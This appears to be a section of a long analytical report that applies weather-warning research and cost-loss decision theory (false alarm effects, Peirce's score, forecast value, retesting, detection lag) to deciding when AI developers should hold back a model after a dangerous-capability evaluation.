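In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people about what they had done, within about a month of 17 storms or warnings. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Their estimate implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduces the odds of acting by about 18 percent.

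The explanation is unclear, because people did not seem to notice the false alarms. Asked how often they occurred, 65 percent of respondents answered 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. The official ratio predicted what people did, but the frequency they perceived did not. The survey covered only 17 places, which may have differed in other ways. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about their result and note that earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had mostly found no such effect.

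A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), also found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. It surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, almost 90 percent of tornado warnings in respondents' counties were false, but respondents estimated 39 percent. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

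In the study, 58 percent of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess future warnings. Relief and gratitude rose sharply when a warning proved false, and anger did not change. These findings rely on self-reports, and people may act less responsibly than they say. False alarm ratios were also so high almost everywhere that the study provides little evidence about what would happen if false alarms became rare.

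*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment that varied how many false alarms participants received. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Groups that received very many or very few false alarms made worse decisions than the others, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and that the researchers described the effect as moderate.

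Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which players could pay to avoid the risk of a loss. A flat recommendation to pay was less persuasive than a probability, because it sounded certain and lost more credibility when nothing happened. Flat recommendations worked better when the advice was to carry on as usual, and combining them with probabilities captured most of the benefits of both.

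In extreme cases, false alarms can have an obvious effect on compliance. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, Washington, where the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else came. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes reduce compliance, but much less than the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model assumes. The evidence gives little support for raising a threshold from 5 to 58 percent.

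### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have measured how false alarms about AI models affect later responses, so any lesson from weather warnings is a hypothesis. Any such lesson also depends on who has to respond.

A developer can hold back its own model without any action from the public. But inside the company, evaluators usually raise the alarm and executives decide how to respond. After several costly holds that turned up nothing, executives might demand stronger evidence or overrule the evaluators. A written rule that made holds automatic would protect against this, unless the executives rewrote it.

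Regulators have to decide whether to act on alarms that companies raise, and they may judge false alarms differently from the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about the thresholds that determine which companies need a safety audit. Some people would rather risk unnecessary audits, while others would rather let a few dangerous companies escape scrutiny. The public matters mainly when its own actions reduce the harm, such as when businesses fix their software before a model that can hack becomes widely available, or when voters support safety rules.

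The size of the effect of false alarms is hard to predict for frontier models because alarms about them are rare, while Americans may hear many tornado warnings over the years. Rarity might keep people attentive or make each apparent mistake more memorable.

The other difference is that people soon learn whether a tornado warning was false, whereas even a true alarm about an AI model can look false if no disaster follows. In the worked example, more than 99 percent of alarms would look false for that reason, whether the developer used the midpoint trigger or the best one. Raising the trigger would reduce the number of alarms but hardly change that share.

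Explaining each alarm may therefore do more for credibility than raising fewer of them. In Trainor's survey, about 41 percent of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35 percent defined it as a warning without good cause. If a developer publishes its evidence, people can judge whether an alarm had good cause. The laboratory results suggest that announcing a probability, such as "we think there is a 20 percent chance that this model has the capability", could also help, though nobody has tested this with AI alarms.

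### Adding a credibility cost

A developer that expects false alarms to reduce later compliance can include the damage in its calculation. Let K be the credibility cost of one false alarm. A false alarm now costs C + K, while a true alarm still costs C. The general formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* has separate terms for the cost of each error, and K belongs in the term for false alarms. The developer should act when:

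likelihood ratio > [(1 − s)/s] × [(C + K)/(L − C)]

The table applies this to the worked example, with illustrative values of K.

| Credibility cost of a false alarm (K) | Probability at which to hold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms worth accepting for one true alarm, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% | 35% | 19 |
| $0.1 billion | 5.9% | 88% | 31% | 16 |
| $0.5 billion | 9.5% | 81% | 21% | 9.5 |
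| $2 billion | 21% | 63% | 9% | 3.8 |

If a false alarm does as much damage to credibility (K) as the hold costs (C), the best trigger moves almost to the midpoint, and about 70 percent of alarms would still be false. If true alarms did the same damage, because no disaster followed them either, K would be added to C for every alarm. The threshold would then be 10 percent, and the best trigger would be exactly at the midpoint.

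The developer can estimate K from how much it would lose if people ignored its alarms. Releasing every model costs an expected $1.00 billion per model, compared with $0.30 billion when the developer uses the best trigger and acts on every alarm, so ignoring the alarms costs an average of $0.70 billion per model. If one false alarm made executives ten percentage points less likely to act on alarms about the next seven models, K would be 0.1 × 7 × $0.70 billion, or about $0.5 billion. If the drop were one percentage point, K would be about $0.05 billion and the trigger score would barely change.

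Misses can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future warnings. If M is the loss of credibility from a miss, the last part of the formula becomes (C + K)/(L + M − C). A higher M lowers the best trigger, while a higher K raises it. In the worked example, these effects cancel out if a miss does 19 times as much damage to trust as a false alarm.

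## Why a more accurate evaluation can be worth less

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
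| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6 percent of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28 percent of his tornado forecasts and less than 1 percent of the others.

### Peirce's score

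The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied to Finley in November 1884 with a short article in Science, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser had made the rest. He measured success as the share made by the infallible forecaster.

Call that share i, and suppose the guesser says "tornado" with probability g. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and never raises a false alarm, so:

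- hit rate = i + (1 − i)g
- false alarm rate = (1 − i)g

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Peirce's score:

i = hit rate − false alarm rate

Finley had a hit rate of 54.9 percent and a false alarm rate of 2.6 percent, so his score was 0.523. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always forecasts "tornado" or always forecasts "no tornado" scores 0.

Peirce's score fixes the problem that Gilbert found, but it weights a hit far more than a false alarm when the event is rare. Finley's record has 54 occasions without a tornado for each one with a tornado, so one extra hit raises the score as much as 54 extra false alarms lower it. If Finley had correctly forecast ten more tornadoes but also raised 390 more false alarms, his score would have risen to 0.58. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* notes that the score approaches the hit rate when events are rare.

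Whether ten more hits would have been worth 390 more false alarms depends on what people do when they hear a warning and what that response costs them. Peirce evidently saw this, because he also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast. Murphy thinks the formula may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. In 1890 Nichols added that the gains from official forecasts should be compared with what people would gain by relying on experience and popular weather signs.

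### What a test is worth to one decision-maker

Relative value puts Nichols's comparison on a scale that runs up to 1. Richardson calculates it from three average expenses. Here s is the base rate:

- Without a test, the decision-maker either always acts or never does, whichever is cheaper. The expense is the smaller of C and sL.
- With a perfect test, the decision-maker acts only when the danger is real, at an expense of sC.
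- With the actual test, the decision-maker pays C after every alarm and suffers L after every miss.

The relative value is then:

(expense without a test − expense with the test) / (expense without a test − expense with a perfect test)

A perfect test has a value of 1. A test with a value of 0 saves nothing, and using one with a negative value leaves the user worse off than ignoring it.

In the worked example, holding every model costs $0.50 billion per model and releasing every model costs $1.00 billion per model, so the cheaper policy without a test costs $0.50 billion. A perfect test would reduce that to $0.05 billion, a saving of $0.45 billion. The imagined test, with an 80 percent hit rate and a 20 percent false alarm rate, reduces it to $0.33 billion, a saving of $0.17 billion. Its relative value is 0.17 divided by 0.45, or 0.38.

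A stricter trigger would make this test more accurate but less valuable. With the 5 percent false alarm rate conventional in science, the test would classify 91 percent of models correctly instead of 80 percent, but its relative value would be −0.07.

Richardson also writes the formula in terms of the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F, the base rate s and the cost-loss ratio a. It simplifies to two cases:

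- If a is below s: value = (1 − F) − [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − a)/a] × (1 − H)
- If a is above s: value = H − [(1 − s)/s] × [a/(1 − a)] × F

When a is below s, the decision-maker would always take precautions without the test, so the test saves money when it correctly gives the all-clear and loses money when it misses a danger. When a is above s, the decision-maker would never take precautions without the test, so it saves money when it correctly detects a danger and loses money when it raises a false alarm.

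The value rises until a reaches s, then falls. When a equals s, the terms in square brackets cancel and both lines become H − F. The maximum relative value of a test is therefore its Peirce score, and only a decision-maker whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate gets it. Always acting and never acting cost that decision-maker the same, so neither is a good default and a test can help most.

Finley's tornado forecasts had a relative value of 0.52 for someone whose cost-loss ratio was 1.8 percent, the base rate of tornadoes in his record. Their value falls to 0.39 at a ratio of 10 percent and to zero at 28 percent. Always forecasting "no tornado" is more accurate but has no value for anyone.

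### When a test cannot help

A test can improve a decision only if its result can change that decision. The probability of danger therefore has to be above C/L after an alarm and below C/L after an all-clear. Stephenson states the same requirement in terms of likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of an alarm, H/F, has to be above [(1 − s)/s] × [a/(1 − a)], the value that sets the best trigger, and that of an all-clear, (1 − H)/(1 − F), has to be below it.

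With a base rate of 10 percent, the hypothetical test therefore helps only people whose cost-loss ratios lie between 2.7 percent (the probability of danger after an all-clear) and 31 percent (the probability of danger after an alarm).

At a cost-loss ratio of 2 percent, the test's relative value is −0.29. A model that passes still has a 2.7 percent probability of being dangerous, which is too high for release, so a developer that released every model that passed would do worse than one that held every model. A developer that understood this would hold every model regardless of the result and have no reason to pay for the test.

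The more harm a disaster could do, the more reliable an all-clear must be to justify skipping precautions. If the cost-loss ratio were 0.5 percent, a test with a false alarm rate of 20 percent would need a hit rate above 96 percent to have any value.

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) compares several weather forecasting systems and finds that their forecasts of rain, wind speed and an upper-air pressure measure also provided little value at cost-loss ratios below 1 percent.

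A low base rate causes the opposite problem, because even an alarm may not justify a precaution. If only 1 percent of models were dangerous, an alarm from the imagined test would raise a model's probability of being dangerous to 3.9 percent, below the 5 percent threshold in the worked example, and the test's relative value would be −0.24. By Stephenson's analysis, alarms justify a precaution only if they occur in less than sH/a of cases. That limit is 16 percent here, but the test raises an alarm for almost 21 percent of models. Stephenson adds that hit rates usually fall as events become more extreme, so a useful system for the rarest events would have to issue fewer warnings than there are events.

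A test also has no value if nobody can act on the result. Doswell and Brooks give the example of hail in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*. Farmers usually get less than an hour's warning, which is too little time to save a crop. They can buy insurance, but that decision depends on how common hail is in the area and hardly at all on the forecast. An evaluation that finishes after a developer has published a model's weights has the same weakness, however accurate it is.

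### Two evaluations compared

Suppose a developer can choose between two hypothetical evaluations. Evaluation A rarely raises a false alarm but misses many dangerous models. Evaluation B catches nearly all dangerous models but also flags many harmless ones. The table compares both with the imagined test from the earlier examples, using a base rate of 10 percent.

| | Evaluation A | Imagined test | Evaluation B |
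|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% | 64% |
| Peirce's score | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Relative value at C/L = 5% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Relative value at C/L = 30% | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.59 |
| Cost-loss ratios at which it helps | 4.3% to 77% | 2.7% to 31% | 0.9% to 21% |

In the worked example, where C/L is 5 percent, B is worth more than three times as much as A, even though A is far more accurate and has a slightly higher Peirce score. For every 1,000 models tested, the developer would miss 40 dangerous ones using A, compared with 5 using B. The 377 extra holds that B requires cost $189 billion, but they prevent an expected loss of $350 billion.

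If the hold cost $3 billion instead of $0.5 billion, C/L would be 30 percent and the ranking would reverse. A would save about half of what a perfect test would, while B would be much worse than releasing every model untested. B's alarms raise the probability of danger only to 21 percent, which is too low to justify a hold that expensive.

Compared with A, B adds 377 holds and removes 35 misses. The two evaluations are equally valuable when the cost of the extra holds equals the loss from those 35 misses, which happens at a cost-loss ratio of 35/377, or 9.3 percent. B is more valuable at lower ratios, and A is more valuable at higher ones.

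This also explains why A scores higher on both accuracy and Peirce's score. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it ranks tests correctly for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 50 percent. Peirce's score ranks them correctly for someone whose ratio equals the base rate, which is 10 percent here, just above the crossover. A developer that picks an evaluation by either score is accepting a cost-loss ratio that may be very different from its own. In this example, the imagined test has the highest Peirce score of the three, but it is not the best choice at a ratio of 5 or 30 percent.

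A does poorly at low cost-loss ratios because its trigger is set too high for them. If each evaluation's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for dangerous models and one for harmless models, A separates the two groups better than B does, with averages 2.3 standard deviations apart instead of 1.9. Lowering A's trigger to the best point for a cost-loss ratio of 5 percent would give it a hit rate of 93 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent. Its accuracy would fall from 94 to 81 percent, but its relative value would rise from 0.14 to 0.65, well above B's. Only someone who can see the scores can make that change, so a reader who learns only that a model passed A has to accept the trigger the evaluators chose.

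### Evidence from weather forecasts

Doswell and Brooks illustrate the difference between accuracy and value with a forecaster who is always wrong. An intelligent user would prepare for the opposite of every forecast and do very well. They call the example contrived, but measurements of actual forecasts also show a gap between accuracy and value, though a less extreme one.

Richardson measured the value of a single rain forecast issued five days ahead by ECMWF, the European weather centre. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40 percent of the value of a perfect forecast. Those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. ECMWF also runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that produce rain gives a probability of rain. These probabilities were worth more than the single forecast to every user and helped a much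 wider range of users, because each could choose the probability at which to act.

Two respectable scores can also give opposite impressions of the same forecasts. ECMWF's probabilities for heavy rain, which fell on about 2 percent of occasions, scored 0.65 on a measure based on the ROC curve but only 0.06 on the Brier skill score, which is based on the squared errors of the probabilities. Richardson explains that the Brier skill score equals the average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Few of these hypothetical users have ratios near 2 percent, where the forecasts were most valuable. The ROC-based score is close to the maximum value, which was about 0.6. Since real cost-loss ratios tend to be low, the few users who found the forecasts very useful may matter more than the majority who found them nearly useless.

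Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based and AI models for European cities in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, and found a contrast much like the one between evaluations A and B. The data released with the study cover about a year of five-day-ahead temperature and wind forecasts, up to March 2025. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model detected more of the hazards, so it was better where protection was cheap compared with the potential loss. The AI model raised fewer false alarms and was better where protection cost more.

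The study also allowed for losses that grow when a city misses several events in a row, and for people who lose trust after repeated false alarms. The results depended heavily on these assumptions and on the cost of protection, and often led to substantially different conclusions than meteorological skill alone would have. This is a reason to be cautious about value estimates too, because a researcher who chose different penalties could have recommended a different model.

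Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found that even small changes in the decision can reverse a ranking of forecasts. They compared ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts with those of an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, for 2021. The two had similar standard scores for temperature 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated farmers who used each model to decide whether to protect their plants from frost. Using the AI model reduced costs by up to 15 percent for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but increased costs by up to 11 percent for plants that mild cold can kill.

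The gap was smaller in their other tests. Authorities deciding whether to take precautions against extreme heat could cut costs by up to 9 percent with the AI model, again despite similar standard scores. The two models performed about equally for wind farms deciding how much power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suspect the models were closer here because the wind decision, like the standard scores, depends on the whole range of wind speeds, while frost and heat decisions depend on a narrow range of temperatures.

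These costs are hypothetical because Raeth and Ludwig could not find a real weather decision with published cost functions, so they invented plausible ones. They also checked each model against a different record of the weather, which may account for part of the difference. Hypothetical costs are normal in this research. *The economic value of weather forecasts*, a review of 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports, found that most studies use theoretical models and that estimates of the benefits span several orders of magnitude, even within a single subsector. The evidence that rankings depend on the user is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular saving.

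Sometimes the choice of forecast barely matters. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) compares several ways of turning rain forecasts into a signal to act. Two leading methods had similar value for most users, and one was better only for users with high cost-loss ratios. By the sixth day, all the methods had about the same value.

### What an evaluation report should publish

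Weather researchers have a standard way of reporting results to people with different stakes. In *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, Wilks (2001) proposed a curve showing a forecast's relative value at every meaningful cost-loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, evaluates its forecasts this way over a wide range of ratios.

Such curves can show differences that a single score misses. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a set of many forecasts with a single forecast. For unusually strong winds one day ahead, the set had the higher maximum value, 0.34 against 0.23. But it was useful only at cost-loss ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the single forecast was useful from 0.08 to 0.28. A user with a ratio of 0.27 would therefore do better with the single forecast, despite its lower maximum value.

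In *From Forecast Skill to Forecast Value* (2026), Olivetti's team recommends that developers of forecasting models evaluate real-world value as well as skill. Applied to dangerous capability evaluations, the same approach suggests publishing:

- the hit rate and the false alarm rate as separate figures, with the number of reference models behind each, since rates from a handful of models are very uncertain
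- both rates at several trigger scores, together with the new model's own score, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser trigger than the developer did
- the base rate that the evaluators assumed and their reasons for it
- the probability of danger after the result, calculated for several base rates
- the range of cost-loss ratios at which the test helps, or preferably the whole value curve

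This works even if the developer does not publish its own estimates of C and L, because readers can supply theirs. The range of useful C/L ratios is also easy to calculate, since it runs from the probability of danger after an all-clear to the probability after an alarm.

Suppose the developer in the worked example published these figures for the imagined test and reported an all-clear. With a base rate of 10 percent, the probability of danger would be 2.7 percent. The developer, with a cost-loss ratio of 5 percent, would be right by its own standard to release the model. A regulator with a ratio of 1 percent would not find the result reassuring enough and could ask for a test with a higher hit rate. If the regulator had good reason to think the base rate was only 2 percent, the same all-clear would reduce the probability to 0.5 percent, and both would agree to the release.

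## Acting now, waiting or testing again

A regulator who doubts an all-clear can ask for another test, and a developer can order one after an alarm. The basic cost-loss rule doesn't cover retesting because it assumes one forecast and one decision. Meteorologists have extended the rule to cases where people expect a better forecast before the event and must decide whether to wait for it.

### When a second forecast is on the way

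*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) uses the example of an event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday at a cost C₂, wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and cancel then at a higher cost C₁, or go ahead and suffer a still larger loss L if the weather is bad.

The solution starts with the later decision and works backwards. On Friday no further forecast is coming, so the organiser should follow the ordinary rule and cancel if the probability of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday the organiser doesn't know what Friday's forecast will be, but can estimate two things about it:

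- p′, the probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel
- p̂, the probability of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast is good enough to go ahead

The expected expenses on Thursday are then:

- Cancel now: C₂
- Wait for Friday: p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

Suppose bad weather would cost the organiser $100,000, while cancelling costs $20,000 on Thursday or $30,000 on Friday. Thursday's forecast gives a 31 percent chance of bad weather. Under the basic rule, the organiser should cancel at once, because 31 percent is above the threshold of 20 percent ($20,000 divided by $100,000). But suppose Friday's forecast has a 40 percent chance of raising the probability to 70 percent, in which case the organiser would cancel, and a 60 percent chance of lowering it to 5 percent, in which case the event would go ahead. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.4 × $30,000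 + 0.6 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $15,000. That is less than the $20,000 cost of cancelling on Thursday, so the organiser should wait. If Friday's forecast were certain to be 31 percent again, the organiser should cancel on Thursday, because waiting would only add $10,000 to the cancellation fee.

The organiser therefore needs to know both the probability and how much the next forecast is likely to change it. Jewson and colleagues show how to estimate the likely change from the past errors of both forecasts when those errors follow a bell curve. They tested the method on 2,760 summer days of temperature forecasts for Stockholm. For most combinations of costs, it did better than always deciding early, always waiting, or applying the basic rule each day. The basic rule sometimes did better when late cancellation cost 50 or 60 percent of the loss, perhaps because of noise in the data.

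### Waiting for a hurricane forecast

A fleet commander in Norfolk, Virginia, who sees a hurricane approaching can order the ships out to sea now or wait six hours for the next forecast. Regnier and Harr (2006) model this kind of choice in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, where preparation is irreversible and costs more the later it starts. In a related conference paper, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, their rule is to prepare if the cost of preparing is less than the probability of a strike times the loss it would cause, minus the value of waiting. If preparing costs 10 percent of that loss and waiting is worth 2 percent of it, the commander should prepare when the strike probability is above 12 percent, instead of 10 percent.

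Regnier and Harr estimated the value of waiting by using historical storm tracks to predict where a storm in any given place was likely to go next. *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) summarises their results for a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Allowing for future forecasts cut expected costs by up to 6 percent in Norfolk and up to 8 percent in Galveston, Texas, compared with applying the basic rule at every forecast. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours, because forecasts often improve a good deal in that window. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about a quarter, but late preparations and strikes on unprotected targets rose slightly.

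The faster a precaution can be put in place, the longer people can wait for better evidence. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, finds that if officials accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76 percent of evacuations will be false alarms. Cutting the lead time they need from 72 hours to 48 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By the same reasoning, a developer that builds and tests its strongest filters before it needs them can wait longer before switching them on.

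### Whether a second test is worth paying for

More testing is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. The first step is to estimate how much the present uncertainty costs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach on Deciding when a Sophisticated Forecasting Technique is Needed* starts the same way in a different setting. In the worked example, an alarm has raised the probability of danger to 31 percent, and the developer's best choice is a six-week hold at $0.5 billion. There is a 69 percent chance that the hold is unnecessary, so knowing the truth at once would save $0.35 billion on average, which is the most that any further test could be worth.

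Running the same kind of test again has no value by itself, because the developer would hold the model whatever the result. If the second test is as good as the first and makes its errors independently, a clean result lowers the probability from 31 to 10 percent, which is still above the 5 percent threshold. Another alarm would only strengthen the case for the hold.

Two more such tests could have some value, because two clean results would lower the probability to 2.7 percent. Repeating the test can also help after an all-clear, when the probability is 2.7 percent and the developer plans to release the model. An alarm from the second test would raise the probability to 10 percent and justify a hold. A developer that retests only after alarms may therefore be spending its money on the less useful tests.

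A single result from a better test can be enough to change the decision. Suppose the better test has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If it is run after the first alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of coming back clean, which would lower the probability of danger from 31 to 2.4 percent.

If the developer starts the hold at once and this test takes two weeks, it can cancel the remaining four weeks if the result is clean. Assuming the cost builds up evenly, that saves $333 million. Releasing the model without the stronger safeguards carries an expected loss of 2.4 percent of $10 billion, or $241 million, so the net saving from a clean result is $92 million. A clean result happens 64 percent of the time, which makes the average saving about $59 million. The developer should pay up to that much for the test.

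An instant result would have been worth $165 million, so the two-week delay removes almost two-thirds of the test's value. A developer choosing between tests should therefore compare their speed as well as their error rates.

### Starting a reversible precaution first

The developer could also wait for the better test before taking any precaution. The table compares the developer's options after the first alarm, excluding the price of the test. It assumes that the expected loss from an unprotected release builds up evenly over 30 weeks, and that withdrawing a released model works perfectly and costs as much as a hold.

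| Choice after the alarm | Expected expense |
|---|---|
| Release the model and do no more testing | $3.08 billion |
| Release it, test, and withdraw it after a second alarm | $0.53 billion |
| Keep it back and test, but start on the safeguards only after a second alarm | $0.50 billion |
| Commit to the full six-week hold | $0.50 billion |
| Start the hold, test, and release early after a clean result | $0.44 billion |

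The developer loses least by starting the hold while it tests, because it is protected during the test, makes progress on the safeguards in case it needs them, and can recover most of the loss if it doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can respond to a warning sign before people have explained it, while a late response may not undo earlier harm.

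The same comparison works for any starting probability of danger. With these figures, the developer should release the model at once if that probability is below about 2 percent. If it is above about 38 percent, the developer should commit to the full hold, because even a clean test result would be too weak to justify ending the hold early. Between those two thresholds, the developer should start the hold and test. The option of ending the hold early therefore lowers the probability at which a hold should begin from 5 percent to about 2 percent.

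When a hurricane threatens, a fleet commander cannot recover the cost of sending the ships out, so the possibility of better information is a reason to wait. For an AI developer, that possibility is instead a reason to start a hold sooner, because the developer can end a hold early but may be unable to undo a release.

This advantage disappears if most of the cost comes at the start. If $0.3 billion of the $0.5 billion were spent on the first day, cancelling the last four weeks would save only $133 million, less than the $241 million expected loss from release. A developer that started the hold would therefore always complete it.

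Holding back a model's release does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal even a model that is only in storage.

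*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by a writer who worries about AI takeover, goes further, arguing that some holds do harm. If a company withholds a model but uses it to build the next one, the gap grows between what the company has and what outsiders have seen. Outsiders then have less time to understand the technology and prepare for it, and power becomes more concentrated. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public release only if development and internal use also slow down. It concedes that a delay probably reduces short-term misuse, the main risk in the worked example. But a developer that accepts the argument should count an added harm, possibly irreversible, for each week it withholds a model without also restricting internal use.

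### Why evaluators may notice a danger late

All these calculations start when a test raises an alarm, but models may have a capability for some time before any test reveals it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this lag mathematically.

Bova and colleagues place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and assume that each test looks for one level of danger. They also assume that there are no false alarms, so a test never detects a level above the model's true one, though it may miss a level the model has reached. Evaluators take the highest level detected as their estimate, which can therefore be too low but never too high.

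Suppose the tests have the same sensitivity, k, at every level. If the danger threshold is y* and models have reached level y, the probability that evaluators have noticed the crossing is:

1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

When models first cross the threshold, the probability that evaluators have noticed is zero, because only tests beyond the threshold can show that models have passed it, and models cannot pass those tests yet. The probability rises as newer models advance. If k is 0.5, evaluators have a 39 percent chance of having noticed by the time models are one level past the threshold, and a 63 percent chance at two levels.

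In one of the paper's illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance one level per period. The less sensitive set of tests detects the crossing 1.5 periods late on average and has a just under 10 percent chance of missing it altogether. Tests four times as sensitive detect it half a period late.

Gaps in the tests are a bigger problem. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, the less sensitive set has a 40 percent chance of never revealing the crossing, compared with about 10 percent for the more sensitive set. If the threshold is above the level where tests become scarce, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

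Sensitive tests just above the threshold therefore shorten the detection lag most directly. But Bova and colleagues warn against spending the whole budget there, because evaluators would not see models approaching the threshold and might conclude that the danger is far away. They recommend dividing the budget between tests for severe dangers and tests for dangers close to what models can already do. They also recommend starting early, since a late start requires more spending in less time. Competition, however, shortens the time for testing. People may also dismiss the first warnings as false positives, especially just before a deadline, so the response may be slow even when detection is quick.

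The figures are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say it is hard to infer the sensitivity of real evaluations. They also assume no false alarms, so their model cannot show how many unnecessary precautions a more sensitive evaluation would trigger.

Bova (2025) uses real data in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* to examine one cause of delay, a tight budget. A test task costs roughly twice as much to run if it would take a person twice as long, so evaluators who are short of money may drop the longest tasks. Bova simulated this for the years 2025 to 2030, with the danger threshold set at tasks that take a person about two weeks.

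The result depended on how the evaluators summarised their data. A weighted score, based on the share of tasks solved at each level of difficulty, showed the crossing late unless the budget was nearly complete, and sometimes never showed it. Another method fitted a curve to success rates at different task lengths and used it to find the length at which the model succeeded half the time. This method showed the crossing without delay, even after large budget cuts. Using it would be an easy improvement if it works in practice. But the simulated models followed the kind of curve that the method assumes, and a real model might improve suddenly on long tasks that nobody had tested.

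### Why fast progress calls for an earlier trigger

Models can also cross a threshold between tests. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger on one test and the developer learns nothing more until the next. If tests are three months apart, each takes two weeks, and the safeguards take six weeks to prepare, about five months can pass before the safeguards are ready. The trigger has to be low enough to allow for five months of progress.

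If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, and the whole process takes T months, the trigger should be the threshold divided by 2^(T/d). The table uses an illustrative threshold of tasks that take a person 40 hours. The first two doubling times are AISI's earlier and later estimates for hacking tasks, and the third is a hypothetical faster rate.

| Doubling time | Trigger if tests are three months apart | Trigger if tests are one month apart |
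|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 26 hours | 31 hours |
| 4.7 months | 19 hours | 26 hours |
| 2.5 months | 10 hours | 17 hours |

Monthly tests at the middle rate of progress allow the same trigger as quarterly tests at the slowest rate, so more frequent testing can make up for faster progress, up to a point. An earlier trigger also means more precautions for models that are still harmless, which is another reason to begin with a reversible step.

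The developer cannot safely wait for an obvious jump in ability before it tests again. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a policy that relies partly on noticing such jumps, because a jump may already be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. The policy allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if progress exceeds the company's safety buffer, but does not specify the buffer's size.

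Another approach is to base a trigger on the speed of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one that a company crosses when its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. The minimum period guards against a false alarm from two releases close together, but three months at five times the baseline rate brings 15 months' worth of progress.

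Waiting for clearer evidence takes longer when the data are noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes simulated tests of a statistical method for detecting sudden accelerations in progress from benchmark scores. When the noise rose from half to four times its usual level, detection took about four times as long. The method also raised fairly many false alarms, so an alarm is a better reason for further tests than for an expensive precaution.

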